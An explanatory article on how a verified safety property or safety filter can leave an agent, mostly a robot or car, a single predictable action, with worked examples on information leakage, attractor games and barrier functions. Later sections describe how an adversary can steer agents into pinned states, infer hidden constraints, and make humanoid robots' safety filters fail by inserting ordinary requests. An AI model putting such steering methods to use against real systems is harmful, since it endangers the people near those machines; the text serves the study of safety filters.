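# When a verified constraint determines an agent's next action

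## How much a known rule reveals about the next action

Engineers, regulators and companies often promise that an agent will behave a certain way in every situation, for example that a robot will never enter an occupied space or that a purchasing program will never pay more than a fixed sum. A verified property is a promise of this kind that other people have good grounds to rely on, such as a mathematical proof, a series of tests, a law that binds the agent, or code that anyone can read. An agent is anything that picks actions one after another, such as a robot, a trading program, a language model or a person under a known rule.

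Outsiders can usually infer little about an agent's next action from a verified property. A robot that never enters an occupied space can still go almost anywhere. But near the limit of what the property allows, it may exclude every action but one. The agent is then pinned, and anyone who knows the property and can see the agent's surroundings also knows its next action. Someone who profits from knowing the action in advance has a reason to create this situation, so it matters how much outsiders can learn from a property, in which states, and which outsiders can learn it. The tools for answering these questions come mostly from the theory of games on graphs and the study of information leaks in computer security.

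### Predicting a property and predicting an action

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew that it would play to win. They could not have listed its moves in advance, since anyone able to do that could play as well as the machine. The article *Vingean uncertainty* uses this case to distinguish predicting the consequences of an agent's behaviour from predicting the behaviour itself. An observer who assigns 5% to each of 20 legal moves will be well calibrated. If Deep Blue were replaced by a player that chose randomly among the same 20 moves, the observer's forecast for the next move would stay the same, but the observer should now expect the machine to lose. Knowing how likely each move is therefore isn't enough to predict the outcome.

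A verified property, like other forecasts of consequences, permanently rules out certain outcomes but doesn't specify the route the agent will take. The article also allows an exception. In a domain that is simple and closed enough, the observer may already know the best play, and then even a very clever player can't surprise the observer. A constraint near its limit can create such a domain for a single move, even in a world that is otherwise far too complicated to predict.

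### The admissible set

Measuring how close an agent is to the limit requires an exact definition of the options it has left, and research on shields provides one. A shield is a kind of safety filter that passes on a controller's command if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the world as a finite set of states with actions that lead from one state to the next. A safety property is a set of states that the agent must never leave. A shield assigns one or more actions to each state so that every run that follows the shield stays inside the set, whatever the surroundings do. One property can have many shields, some of them needlessly cautious. The union of all these shields is also a shield, the most permissive one, and the actions it allows in a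 state s form the admissible set A(s). An action is therefore admissible if the agent can take it and still be able to stay inside the set forever.

Filters in real products may be stricter than this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on shields for learning agents, requires a shield to restrict the agent as rarely as possible, but manufacturers don't have to meet that standard. If a filter is stricter, A(s) includes actions that the filter blocks, and an observer who calculates with A(s) will underestimate how much they know about the agent's next action.

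Let A be the set of all actions that the observer thought possible before he heard of the property, and suppose he held them all equally likely. His uncertainty was log₂|A| bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions he would have needed to find out the action. Once he knows the property and the state, log₂|A(s)| bits remain. The property has given away the difference,

log₂(|A| / |A(s)|).

A robot on a board, for example, can stay where it is or move one square in any of the eight directions, like a chess king. Its makers have proved that it never leaves the board or enters an occupied square. Nothing else can enter the robot's square, so staying put is always safe.

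| Robot's position | Admissible actions | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Disclosed by the property (bits) | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 9 | 3.17 | 0 | 1 in 9 |
| At an edge | 6 | 2.58 | 0.58 | 1 in 6 |
| In a corner | 4 | 2.00 | 1.17 | 1 in 4 |
| In a corner, all three neighbouring squares occupied | 1 | 0 | 3.17 | certain |

The property is the same in every row of the table and only the state differs, which makes averages misleading. On an empty board of 64 squares, 36 squares are in the open, 24 lie along an edge and 4 are corners. If the robot is equally likely to be on any of them, the property reveals 0.29 bits on average, which seems negligible. But that average leaves out the state in the bottom row, which occurs only when there are objects on the board.

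### Bits against guesses

An adversary who wants to act before the agent does needs to know how likely he is to guess the next action correctly in one try, rather than how many questions it would take to identify it. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) bases its measure of leakage on this chance. The vulnerability V is the probability of the secret's most likely value, and the min-entropy is log₂(1/V) bits. The leak is the min-entropy before the observation minus the min-entropy after it. Shannon entropy, the more usual measure, is the average of log₂(1/p) over all values, weighted by their probabilities p. The two entropies are equal when all values are equally likely, which is why a single table could show both the robot's entropy and the chance of guessing its action, since 2.00 bits is equivalent to a chance of 1 in 4.

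Shannon entropy and min-entropy differ when some actions are likelier than others. Suppose the robot, in the open, goes north 60% of the time and takes each of the other eight actions 5% of the time. Its Shannon entropy is 2.17 bits, about the same as for four or five equally likely actions. Guessing among that many equally likely actions would succeed a little over a fifth of the time, but always guessing north here would succeed 60% of the time. The min-entropy, 0.74 bits, corresponds to that 60% chance. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) cites a proof by Pliam that the gap between Shannon entropy and the number of guesses needed for a given chance of success is unbounded.

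Averaging over situations misleads in a similar way. Smith's own example uses programs that leak a secret number, and *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) repeats it with a 64-bit number. The first program prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. By Shannon's measure the second program leaks more, 9 bits against about 8.2. But someone watching the first program learns the whole number in one run out of eight, while someone watching the second has only a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing it.

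The king-move robot can show the same reversal. Suppose one robot spends seven eighths of its time in the open and one eighth pinned in a blocked corner, while another always patrols an edge. The roaming robot keeps 2.77 bits of uncertainty on average and the patrolling robot 2.58, so the roaming robot is harder to predict by Shannon's measure. Yet an observer who sees the state and guesses every time will be right about the roaming robot in 22% of cases and about the patrolling one in 17%. Smith remarks that if a wrong guess would set off an alarm, a leak that occasionally reveals everything may be the more dangerous kind, because the adversary can tell when he knows the answer and guess only then. An adversary of the roaming robot can do this by waiting until it is pinned in the corner, where its next move is certain.

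Smith acknowledges that a single number can't distinguish some threats. A program that always prints all but the last three bits of a secret gets almost the same min-entropy score as one that prints the whole secret an eighth of the time, though the threats are different. A later generalisation, g-leakage, lets the analyst specify what the adversary gains from each guess, so that the measure fits the attack. These refinements make no difference for an agent whose next action is already determined, because its remaining uncertainty is 0 bits on either measure.

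### Three ways of being pinned

An agent can be pinned whether A(s) holds one action, several, or none of the ordinary ones. The king-move robot in its blocked corner is pinned by feasibility, because only one action is admissible. A courier who never breaks the speed limit and is paid per delivery is pinned by preference on an empty motorway, because he may drive at any speed up to the limit but will drive at the limit. A factory arm is pinned by fallback when a person blocks every movement it could make. It then cuts its power, which is the default described in its manual.

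When feasibility determines the action, the observer needs to know only the property and the state. When preference determines it, he must also know the agent's goal. In that case log₂(|A| / |A(s)|), which counts admissible actions, badly understates his advantage, because the courier has dozens of lawful speeds but the observer needs only one guess. The one-try measure captures this advantage. When no action is admissible and the agent falls back on a default, the observer must know the default. The formula would then divide by zero, and the sensible fix is to count the default as a set of one.

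Designers of shields must define a concrete safe default for every unsafe action in advance. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes the usual shield, which checks each action the agent proposes, forwards it if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes the default. Anyone who has the list of defaults and can tell that the agent is about to propose an unsafe action can look up what it will do instead.

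Whether a case counts as feasibility or fallback depends partly on how the designers classify the agent's actions. The robot in the blocked corner is a case of feasibility because staying put was one of its nine ordinary moves. If the designers had treated staying put as an emergency stop, it would be a case of fallback. The observer would make the same prediction either way, but the remedy may differ, because it is easier for a designer to give an agent several defaults to choose from than to create free squares on a board.

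### What the observer has to know

To infer an agent's next action, an observer needs the property, the state, and confidence that the property holds. Makers often publish the property. The state is harder to get than it looks, because the agent acts on what its sensors report, so the observer has to know those readings as well as the scene itself. Sometimes there are only a few readings. In a line of cars that Brorholt and colleagues use as a test case, each following car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, all of which a bystander could measure with a radar gun. An observer who is unsure of the state is correspondingly less sure of the next action. If there is an even chance that one of the three squares around the cornered robot is free, and the robot picks evenly among its options, the observer should expect it to stay with probability 3/4.

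If the observer assigns probability c to the property holding, and the property leaves only one action, his prediction will be right with probability at least c. A proof supports that prediction better than long observation does. Suppose he has watched the robot pass near occupied squares 300 times without entering one. At 95% confidence, he can exclude only exception rates above roughly 1%, and only for situations like the ones he watched. In most of those, the robot had plenty of other places to go and could easily avoid the occupied square. His record doesn't show whether it would still do so with every way out blocked, which is the situation someone who corners the robot will create. A proof covers every state in the model, including those that have never occurred.

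The guarantee holds only in the model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the shield comes from a game that counts a state as safe if the specification is intact or if the model of the environment has broken down, so the guarantee lapses once the world stops behaving as the designers assumed. The same weakness is easier to see in the line of cars. No shield can guarantee that a car in the middle keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, because the car behind might ram it, and after a crash it can no longer control anything. Brorholt and colleagues obtain a shield only by letting each car assume that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind then ensures. An observer who relies on the middle car keeping a safe distance therefore also relies on the car behind doing so.

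For some agents a proof may be out of reach. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study agents that consist of a language model and a computer on which it can run programs. In their central construction, the agent runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes, and Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that. Bounding the agent's memory and running time makes the question decidable but PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that no known method is fast in the worst case. These results concern methods that must work for every agent, so a proof may still be possible for a particular agent built with that proof in mind, and it is easy for a robot on 64 squares. For a general-purpose agent with access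 to tools, though, the observer will mostly have to rely on tests and published rules, so his confidence will be more like confidence in a habit than in a proof.

### Why more leaks than the rule suggests

A property that looks harmless by itself may reveal much more when combined with another, but people usually judge each property separately. Suppose an agent has four actions, a, b, c and d. One property leaves {a, b, c} and discloses 0.42 bits. Another leaves {c, d} and discloses 1 bit. Whoever knows both knows that the agent will do c, and has learned 2 bits, which is more than the sum. A warehouse robot in front of a doorway could be in this position. Because someone is standing in the doorway, the robot's collision property allows it only to wait, reverse or turn left. A site rule against waiting or reversing in front of doors allows it only to turn left or drive through, so it turns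 left. The robot's maker published the collision property and the warehouse published the site rule, and neither was enough on its own to predict the movement.

The number of bits that two properties reveal separately does not determine how many they reveal together. Two properties that exclude the same actions reveal no more together than either does alone, while two that exclude different actions may leave a single action or none. Smith noticed a related problem. Testing whether a secret number equals a given value and testing whether it exceeds a given value each leak 1 bit on his measure, but repeated equality tests narrow down the secret slowly, while repeated comparisons do so very quickly. In the terms of Brorholt and colleagues, two sets of rules combine by keeping only the actions that both allow in each state, and the combination is legitimate only if every state has at least one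 such action. In a state that has none, the agent must break a rule or resort to a default.

The other reason a known rule reveals more than its wording is that it also constrains the agent's future. The words concern what the agent does now, but an action is admissible only if it leaves the agent with an admissible action at every later step. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) defines a state as blocking if it has no available action, or if every available action leads to a blocking state. One applies the second condition repeatedly until it adds no new states, then removes all the blocking states and the moves that lead into them.

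Brorholt and colleagues let their cars choose once a second between braking, holding speed and accelerating, at −2, 0 or +2 metres per second squared. Suppose one such car is moving at 4 metres per second, 7 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the rule is that the gap must never reach zero. After one second the gap will be 4 metres if the car brakes, 3 if it holds its speed and 2 if it accelerates. All three choices satisfy the rule so far, so an observer who only reads the rule learns nothing about the next action. But a car that holds its speed will travel another 3 metres in the following second even under full braking, and hit the obstacle. A car that accelerates will reach 6 metres per second and then need 5 metres when it has only 2. A car that brakes for both seconds stops 3 metres short. An observer who works this out knows that the car will brake now, which is a disclosure of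 1.58 bits.

Two properties can together rule out actions that neither rules out alone. An action may be admissible under each property but lead to a state where no action is admissible under both. The agent can then still satisfy either property, but not both. An observer who knows several properties should therefore combine them into one and compute its admissible set, which is sometimes smaller than the intersection of the separate sets.

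### Steering as a game solved backwards

So far the observer has waited for the agent to run out of options. An adversary can instead try to steer the agent, which means changing its state, or its belief about its state, so that the admissible set shrinks. The adversary can calculate which states this will work from by starting at the end and working backward.

We can model the situation as a game in which the adversary and the agent take turns. Let S₀ be the set of states in which it is the agent's turn and the agent is pinned. Each later set Sᵢ₊₁ contains everything in Sᵢ, every state in which the adversary is to move and at least one of his moves leads into Sᵢ, and every state in which the agent is to move and all of its admissible actions lead into Sᵢ. The rule requires all of the agent's actions to lead into Sᵢ because the agent could otherwise choose one that doesn't. From any state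 in Sᵢ, the adversary can force the agent into a pinned state within i moves, counting both players' moves. Game theorists call the union of these sets the attractor. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) gives the recursion in this form for an arbitrary target.

In another example with the king-move robot, the adversary has two crates and can set one down per turn on any free square. The robot stands on b2 (in chess notation), diagonally next to the corner a1. All the squares around it are occupied except a1 and c3, and the floor beyond c3 is open.

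It is the adversary's move, and he cannot pin the robot with one crate because two neighbouring squares are free. If he closes a1, the robot leaves through c3. If he closes c3, the robot can stay on b2 or step into the corner at a1. He then closes whichever of those two squares is empty, and the robot can only stay where it is. Numbered from the end backward, the pinned positions belong to S₀, the positions where he is about to place the last crate belong to S₁, the position where either of the robot's choices leaves it pinned belongs to S₂, and the starting position belongs to S₃. The adversary can count on this result only because the robot has promised never to enter an occupied square. A robot that might push through a crate would have another way out.

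To do this properly, the observer runs the same procedure twice. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes the first run, in which the target is the set of states that violate the property. The attractor then contains every state from which the agent's surroundings can force a violation, and the agent is safe everywhere outside it. An action is admissible if it is sure to keep the agent outside the attractor. Once the observer knows the admissible actions A(s) for each state, they mark the pinned states, remove the inadmissible actions and run the procedure again with the pinned states as the target.

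Both runs are quick for a small world. Bose and colleagues report that the running time is proportional to the number of edges in the graph, which represent possible moves. But the graph grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Brorholt and colleagues report that shields for their test cases took hours to compute as a whole and seconds once they had split the problem among the agents. Ready-made software can compute shields for simple grids. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a tool that turns a grid world into a formal model with a single function call and computes a worst-case shield for it, in one case against an adversary that tries to catch the agent. Such a shield is a table of the actions permitted in each state. It is designed to protect the agent, but an observer can also use it to find the states where only one action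 is permitted.

An adversary usually wants a particular action, such as braking or turning left, so he keeps in the target only the pinned states whose one remaining action is the one he wants. This takes no more computation than before, and the attractor can only shrink. But Bose and colleagues show that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if he must bring the agent into each of several target sets, in any order, even when no set has more than three states. It remains tractable when each set has a single state.

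The construction does not depend on how the agent chooses among its admissible actions. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018), for example, shows how to plan routes that fulfil a task while being as unpredictable as possible. Such randomness helps an agent while it is outside the attractor. Inside, every admissible action leads towards a pinned state if the adversary plays well, so a random choice among them does too.

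Limiting the adversary's moves does help. Tumova and Dimarogonas start from games in which the controlled machine cannot guarantee safety alone, and look for the fewest moves that must be forbidden to the other side to make safety possible. Their example is a pedestrian who might jump in front of a car. Banning pedestrians from crossing the street would keep everyone safe but is far too broad, since advising them not to cross when a car is close is enough. A similar search, with pinned states in place of collisions, would find the moves that must be forbidden to an adversary for the agent to keep a choice. For the robot on b2, it is enough to forbid anyone to set a crate on c3.

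## A robot's safety filter at the edge of its safe states

The king-move robot could stop immediately on any square. Real robots have momentum, so whether one can still avoid an obstacle depends on its speed as well as its position. Control engineers can calculate which states still allow a robot to avoid the obstacle, and they build safety filters from the results. An observer can use the same methods to calculate, in metres and seconds, where the robot's choices start to narrow and where it has no choice left.

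### The safe set

The most thorough of these methods is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. In the form that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, teach to control engineers, the designer begins with a constraint set, which contains every state the robot may be in, such as all positions on a race track at permitted speeds. A function l(x) measures how far the state x is from the nearest forbidden state, and is negative if x is itself forbidden. The value of a state is then

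V(x) = max over all ways of driving (min over all future times of l).

V(x) is the smallest signed distance from failure that the robot will reach if it starts in state x and drives as safely as possible. The robot can avoid failure forever if V(x) is zero or more, but not if V(x) is negative, so the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set.

When time runs in steps, the value satisfies

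V(x) = min{ l(x), max over commands u of V(next state) }.

Applying this equation repeatedly until the values stop changing does the same job as solving a safety game backward on a graph.

Wang and colleagues draw the safe set for a small car on a track. The faster the car goes, the farther the set lies from the edges of the track, because a fast car needs more room to stop or turn. The same spot can be well inside the safe set at low speed and outside it at high speed, so an observer can't tell which from a map of the track and the car's position alone.

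Wind and modelling errors shrink the safe set further. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) treats them as an opponent who always pushes in the worst direction. In one example, a blimp flies at 2 metres per second among spherical obstacles in winds of up to 0.5 metres per second. At the boundary of its safe set, the blimp has to steer as if the worst wind were blowing. If the real wind is milder, the blimp drifts back inside the set, where it can steer freely again.

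An outsider who knows a machine's speed, brakes and steering can in principle compute the safe set, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. Borquez and colleagues needed a grid of about 5.6 million points for the blimp, which has four variables. For a rocket with six, which had to reach a landing pad rather than avoid obstacles, they trained a neural network to approximate the value of each state instead of using a grid. Training took about two hours on one graphics card.

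### What the filter does at the boundary

The simplest filter built on V is the least restrictive filter. While V(x) is above zero, it passes on whatever the robot's ordinary controller commands. When V(x) reaches zero, it substitutes the safety command, which steers hardest away from the forbidden states.

This filter is named for how seldom it intervenes. When it does intervene, it leaves the robot no choice, and its command depends only on the state. An observer therefore doesn't need to know where the robot was going or why, which makes the robot as predictable as one forced into its fallback. The safety command is also easy to recognise because it is usually at the limit of what the motors can do. In the blimp example, the commands jumped to the limits of the controls when the filter intervened near an obstacle.

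The smoother variant replaces the single safety command with a set of safe commands. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (Wang, Dhande and Bansal, 2024) defines this set. When the robot's state is inside the safe set, the safe commands are all those the robot can execute. On the boundary, they are only those that hold V constant. The smooth least restrictive filter of Borquez and colleagues picks the safe command nearest to the one the robot intended, so the robot's preference determines which safe command it executes. An observer who knows both the state and the intended command can predict the result exactly, because there is only one nearest command.

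Borquez and colleagues note that if a machine has one control, only one command holds V constant. With several controls, a line or a plane of commands can hold it constant, though often far fewer do. V already assumes the best possible driving, so no command can raise it unless the robot is touching the forbidden region itself. Everywhere else, the commands that hold V constant are the best available, and several can tie for best only if they differ in ways that don't affect safety.

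A forklift that has reached the last point at which it can stop before a wall must brake fully, but it can still raise or lower its fork, because the fork's height doesn't change the stopping distance. The smooth filter leaves the planned fork movement unchanged, while the least restrictive filter replaces the whole command, including the fork movement. Many commands are admissible at this point, but an adversary can still be certain that the forklift will brake, because all of them include full braking.

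### A braking car

A car that controls only its acceleration shows how quickly its choice of safe actions disappears. It travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Every 0.1 seconds it sets its acceleration, a, between −8 and +4 metres per second squared. The verified property is that it can always stop before the obstacle.

At full braking, a car moving at speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. Suppose the obstacle is d metres away and the car applies a for one step. It travels 2 + 0.005a metres and ends at a speed of 20 + 0.1a. The command is admissible if the remaining distance is enough for a full stop from the new speed:

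d − (2 + 0.005a) ≥ (20 + 0.1a)² / 16.

Multiplied out, this becomes

d ≥ 27 + 0.255a + 0.000625a².

The right-hand side is 28.03 for a = +4, so beyond 28.03 metres the car may choose any acceleration. It is 27 for a = 0, so at 27 metres the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. Solving for a gives −3.96 at 26 metres and exactly −8 at 25 metres.

The number of bits depends on how finely the car can set its acceleration. The table is based on two assumptions: the car sets its acceleration in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 possible commands, and an observer initially considers every command equally likely.

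| Distance to obstacle (m) | Highest admissible acceleration (m/s²) | Commands left | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Disclosed by the property (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.03 or more | +4 | 121 | 6.92 | 0 |
| 27 | 0 | 81 | 6.34 | 0.58 |
| 26 | −3.96 | 41 | 5.36 | 1.56 |
| 25.1 | −7.59 | 5 | 2.32 | 4.60 |
| 25 | −8 | 1 | 0 | 6.92 |

The first two metres of narrowing reveal about 1.5 bits, and the last metre reveals more than five. Finer pedal steps would add about three bits to the remaining uncertainty in every row except the last, where it stays at zero however fine the steps are.

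The car goes from being free to choose any command to having to brake fully within a zone three metres wide, which it crosses in 0.15 seconds. A car that holds its speed can choose any command at 29 metres. One step later, at 27 metres, it can still hold its speed, but one step after that it must brake as hard as possible. The zone's width depends on the 0.1-second step. If the car updated its command a hundred times a second, the zone would shrink to about 30 centimetres. If it did so continuously, the zone would vanish, leaving the rule of the least restrictive filter, which allows any command inside the safe set and requires full braking at its boundary.

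Once the car is pinned, it stays pinned until it stops. After one step of full braking from 25 metres, it is moving at 19.2 metres per second and is 23.04 metres from the obstacle. It needs 19.2²/16 = 23.04 metres to stop, so it is on the boundary again and must again brake fully. The same holds at every later step. An observer who sees the car at 25 metres therefore knows its next 25 commands, or 2.5 seconds of driving, as long as the obstacle doesn't move.

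An adversary who wants to force a predictable stop has to make the obstacle appear within a narrow range of distances. If it appears at 24 metres, no command can prevent a crash. At 29 metres, the car can still take any action for a moment. A lower approach speed would give the car more room. At 15 metres per second it would need only 14.1 metres to stop, so at 25 metres from the obstacle it could still accelerate as hard as its engine allows.

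### Barrier functions narrow the choice earlier

A safety filter that intervenes only at the boundary of the safe states may let a car drive normally until the last moment and then apply the brakes with full force, which is uncomfortable for passengers. Small delays can also make such a filter fail. When Borquez and colleagues simulated the blimp, both filters that wait for the boundary let it slip slightly into the obstacles because the simulation ran in discrete steps on a coarse grid. Many engineers therefore prefer control barrier functions, which start to intervene well before the boundary.

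A barrier function h(x) is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In discrete time, the filter requires every command to satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The robot may thus use up at most a fraction γ of its current margin in one step. Far from the boundary, that fraction is large in absolute terms and excludes nothing. Near the boundary it is small, and only cautious commands comply.

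For the braking car, a natural choice of h is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, d − v²/16. At 20 metres per second, a command a uses up 2 + 0.255a + 0.000625a² metres of this margin. That is 3.03 metres for full acceleration, 2 for holding speed, 1 for braking at 3.96 metres per second squared and 0 for full braking. If γ is 1, the car may use up its whole margin at once, and the condition is the original rule. If γ is 0.1, a command is allowed only if the car has at least ten times as much margin as the command uses.

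| Highest admissible acceleration (m/s²) | Distance if γ = 1 (m) | Distance if γ = 0.1 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 28.03 | 55.3 |
| 0 | 27 | 45 |
| −3.96 | 26 | 35 |
| −8 | 25 | 25 |

With γ at 0.1, the filter starts narrowing the choice of commands 55 metres from the obstacle, and at 20 metres per second the zone is 1.5 seconds long instead of 0.15. Each step leaves at least nine tenths of the margin, so in exact arithmetic the margin never falls to zero and full braking never becomes the only command left.

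The barrier condition leaves the car more options for longer, which helps it stay unpredictable to an observer who knows nothing of its goals. But an observer who knows that the car wants to keep its speed can work out every command once the filter starts to interfere. Under the original rule, that doesn't happen until the car has passed 27 metres. Under the barrier condition, the filter interferes from 45 metres on, and the car then always takes the highest acceleration permitted, which is 0 at 45 metres and −0.79 one step later, at 43 metres. The condition and the car's preference therefore determine its action together for longer than under the original rule.

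He now also needs to know γ and h, which the designer chooses, while the safe set follows from the property and the car's brakes. An observer who wrongly believed that γ was 0.2 would expect the car to hold its speed at 43 metres. Wang and colleagues stress in their tutorial that there is no general method for finding h, and that different valid choices define different safe sets, often smaller than the largest one. Two cars with the same brakes and the same verified property may therefore start braking at different points.

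Borquez and colleagues tested a filter of this type, which they call smooth blending, using V as h. In their experiments with a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, the other two filters switched on only near obstacles, while smooth blending was active throughout. Raising the parameter changed the blimp's route from a long, winding one well clear of the obstacles to one that passed fairly close to them. Borquez and colleagues recommend a high setting, which keeps the motion smooth and reduces performance only slightly. At that setting, the filter also leaves most of the robot's commands unchanged until the robot is close to the boundary.

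### From the command back to the constraint

An observer who doesn't know the constraint may be able to infer it from what the filter does. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how robots that work together can do this. In its running example, two robots with no radio link carry a piece of furniture, and one knows about an obstacle that the other can't see. The second robot knows what command the first intended, because both plan the shared task in the same way, and it sees the filtered command that the first carried out. It calculates where the obstacle is from the difference between the two commands.

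The calculation relies on the filter changing the intended command as little as possible. The smallest sufficient change pushes the robot directly away from the obstacle, so the difference between the intended and filtered commands gives the obstacle's direction. When the filter intervenes, the robot uses exactly the share of its margin that the barrier condition allows, so h(next) equals (1 − γ)h(now). For a circular obstacle of known radius, this is a quadratic equation for the distance, with exactly one solution on the correct side of the robot.

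A simplified case on a straight line shows the arithmetic. A robot at position 0 must stay at least 1 metre from a post that only it knows about. Its barrier function is the squared distance to the post minus 1, and γ is 0.2. It intended to advance 1 metre but advanced only 0.506. The filter held it back, so the post must be ahead. If the post is at position p, then

(p − 0.506)² − 1 = 0.8 (p² − 1).

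The solutions are 5.00 and 0.06. The second would put the post behind the robot's new position, so the post stands at 5 metres. If the robot had intended to advance only 0.4 metres, the filter would have allowed it. The observer could then have concluded only that no post stood between the robot and a point about 4.05 metres ahead.

Nguyen and colleagues state three conditions for recovering the hidden parameters from a single observation. The constraint must be active, meaning the filter changed the command because of it. The robot's controls must be able to push it in at least as many independent directions as there are hidden parameters, for example two for an obstacle on a floor. The barrier function's slope must also change with each hidden parameter. Circular and elliptical obstacles always meet this third condition and also give a unique solution.

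A second active constraint makes the problem harder. Robots that carry something together must also keep the right distance from each other, and if this rule and the obstacle both change a command, the equations leave one number undetermined. Nguyen and colleagues then search numerically for a solution close to the one they would get from the obstacle alone. They prove that the search converges under suitable conditions, but the theorem guarantees only that a certain error measure goes to zero. Their experiments give better evidence that the search converges on the true obstacle.

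The paper reports 100 simulations in which two robots crossed an area with two or three randomly placed obstacles. It compares its calculation with a trial-and-error method that adjusts a guessed obstacle until the filter would have produced the observed command. It also compares the barrier condition with a plain rule that only forbids entering the obstacle's circle.

| Filter rule and inference method | Obstacles discovered | False obstacles per run | Collisions per run |
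|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, direct calculation | 90% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Barrier condition, trial and error | 80% | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| Plain rule, direct calculation | 19% | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Plain rule, trial and error | 0% | 0.0 | 6.7 |

The filter rule mattered more than the inference method. Under the plain rule, the robot that knew about an obstacle often turned away only after its partner had hit it. The barrier condition changes commands earlier, as it did for the braking car, so the partner can learn from the change while there is still time to avoid the obstacle.

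The method also worked on two dog-sized, four-legged Unitree Go2 robots connected by a rope. Only the rear robot had information about the obstacles. The front robot inferred and avoided a round object in one trial and the edges of a gap between two walls in another. The conditions were favourable because motion-capture cameras tracked both robots and each had direct access to the other's filtered command. An outside observer would have to estimate a robot's commands from its movements and guess its plan.

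Nguyen and colleagues designed the method for cooperating robots. The robots take turns acting on their private knowledge while the others watch, and the acting robot keeps extra distance from obstacles so that its partners are safe before they have learned anything. But the mathematics doesn't require the observer to be friendly. A company that keeps a robot's constraint secret can't count on it staying secret once the constraint is active and someone who knows the robot's plan is watching. While the constraint is inactive, the intended and filtered commands are the same, so the calculation can't recover the constraint. An adversary who wanted to learn the constraint would therefore have a reason to bring the robot close to the boundary, even before he had any use for its next action.

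### Steering humanoid robots with ordinary requests

A simple request may be enough to put a robot in a bad state. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, study humanoid robots that serve several people at once, such as a hospital robot that delivers medication. While the robot is on its way to a patient, a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water first. The request is legitimate and the robot can fulfil it safely. But when it returns to its original task, it starts from a different posture or speed, and from there its safety filter can't prevent a collision.

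Bao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the robot can do the original task when left alone, can also do the inserted task, and then fails at the original one. This excludes tasks that were dangerous anyway. A failure can be a collision or a standstill.

The attacker in Bao and colleagues' study knows which filter the robot uses and with what settings, where the obstacles are, and where the robot's current task begins and ends. The researchers consider this realistic for a robot on general sale, since anyone can buy the same model and examine its software, and many workplaces are easy to observe. The attacker can rehearse on a simulation or a copy of the robot. During the attack, he can only submit requests like any other user. He doesn't break into the software, deceive the sensors or touch the robot. The researchers also assume that the robot's scheduler will fit a new request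 in before an unfinished task.

#### Seven filters and two ways to fail

Bao and colleagues tested seven filters from three families. The Safe Set Algorithm requires a robot to retreat at a fixed rate once it has come too close to an obstacle. The Sublevel Safe Set algorithm requires a faster retreat the further the robot has gone past the safe distance. A control barrier function limits the robot's approach at all times. Each also has a relaxed version, which can loosen the requirement, at a penalty, when no command can meet it. The seventh filter, the Projected Safe Set Algorithm, first calculates the smallest loosening that makes the requirement possible to meet, then follows the task as closely as that allows.

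All seven failed in at least one of two ways. If the required retreat is too slow, the filter works as designed, but the robot still collides because its momentum carries it into the obstacle before the retreat takes effect. If the required retreat is too fast, the motors can't produce it from the robot's current posture, and no command satisfies the filter. Several requirements can also conflict, so that the robot could meet each one alone but not all of them together.

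A robot using the Safe Set Algorithm as its safety filter moved its right arm past an obstacle in front of its chest. After an inserted request, the arm came back too fast, and the filter reacted but couldn't turn it in time to prevent a collision. Bao and colleagues eliminated the collision by raising the rate at which the filter required the arm to retreat, but the failure returned when they raised it further. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle had changed during the movement, at one point from the wrist to the elbow, and the motors could not move each part away equally fast. Only a narrow range of settings worked, and that range varies with the obstacle and task.

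Both failures occur because these filters choose a command for the present step only, whereas V(x) in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis covers the whole future. A command can pass the filters' check and still lead to a blocking state, so some of the commands they let through aren't admissible.

#### What the trials found

In a first round of simulations, each with a single obstacle, Bao and colleagues found at least one successful attack on each filter. They chose both the obstacle's position and the inserted request, which an ordinary visitor couldn't do, so this round shows only that there are situations where an attack can succeed.

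The second round used 35 scenarios from SPARK, a simulation testbed for humanoid safety. All were already known to be vulnerable, and there were five for each filter. The experiment compared an automated search for harmful requests with requests picked at random. Both methods found at least one successful attack in every scenario. The search found three times as many successful attacks as the random baseline according to the abstract, but 1.86 times as many according to the introduction. The results table supports the lower figure, with 3,277 successful attacks against 1,760. The table also lists 40 scenarios instead of the 35 in the text, and its success rates of 65.5% and 35.2% match 40 scenarios with 125 trials each. The difference in scenario count doesn't affect the ratio, because both methods had the same number of trials.

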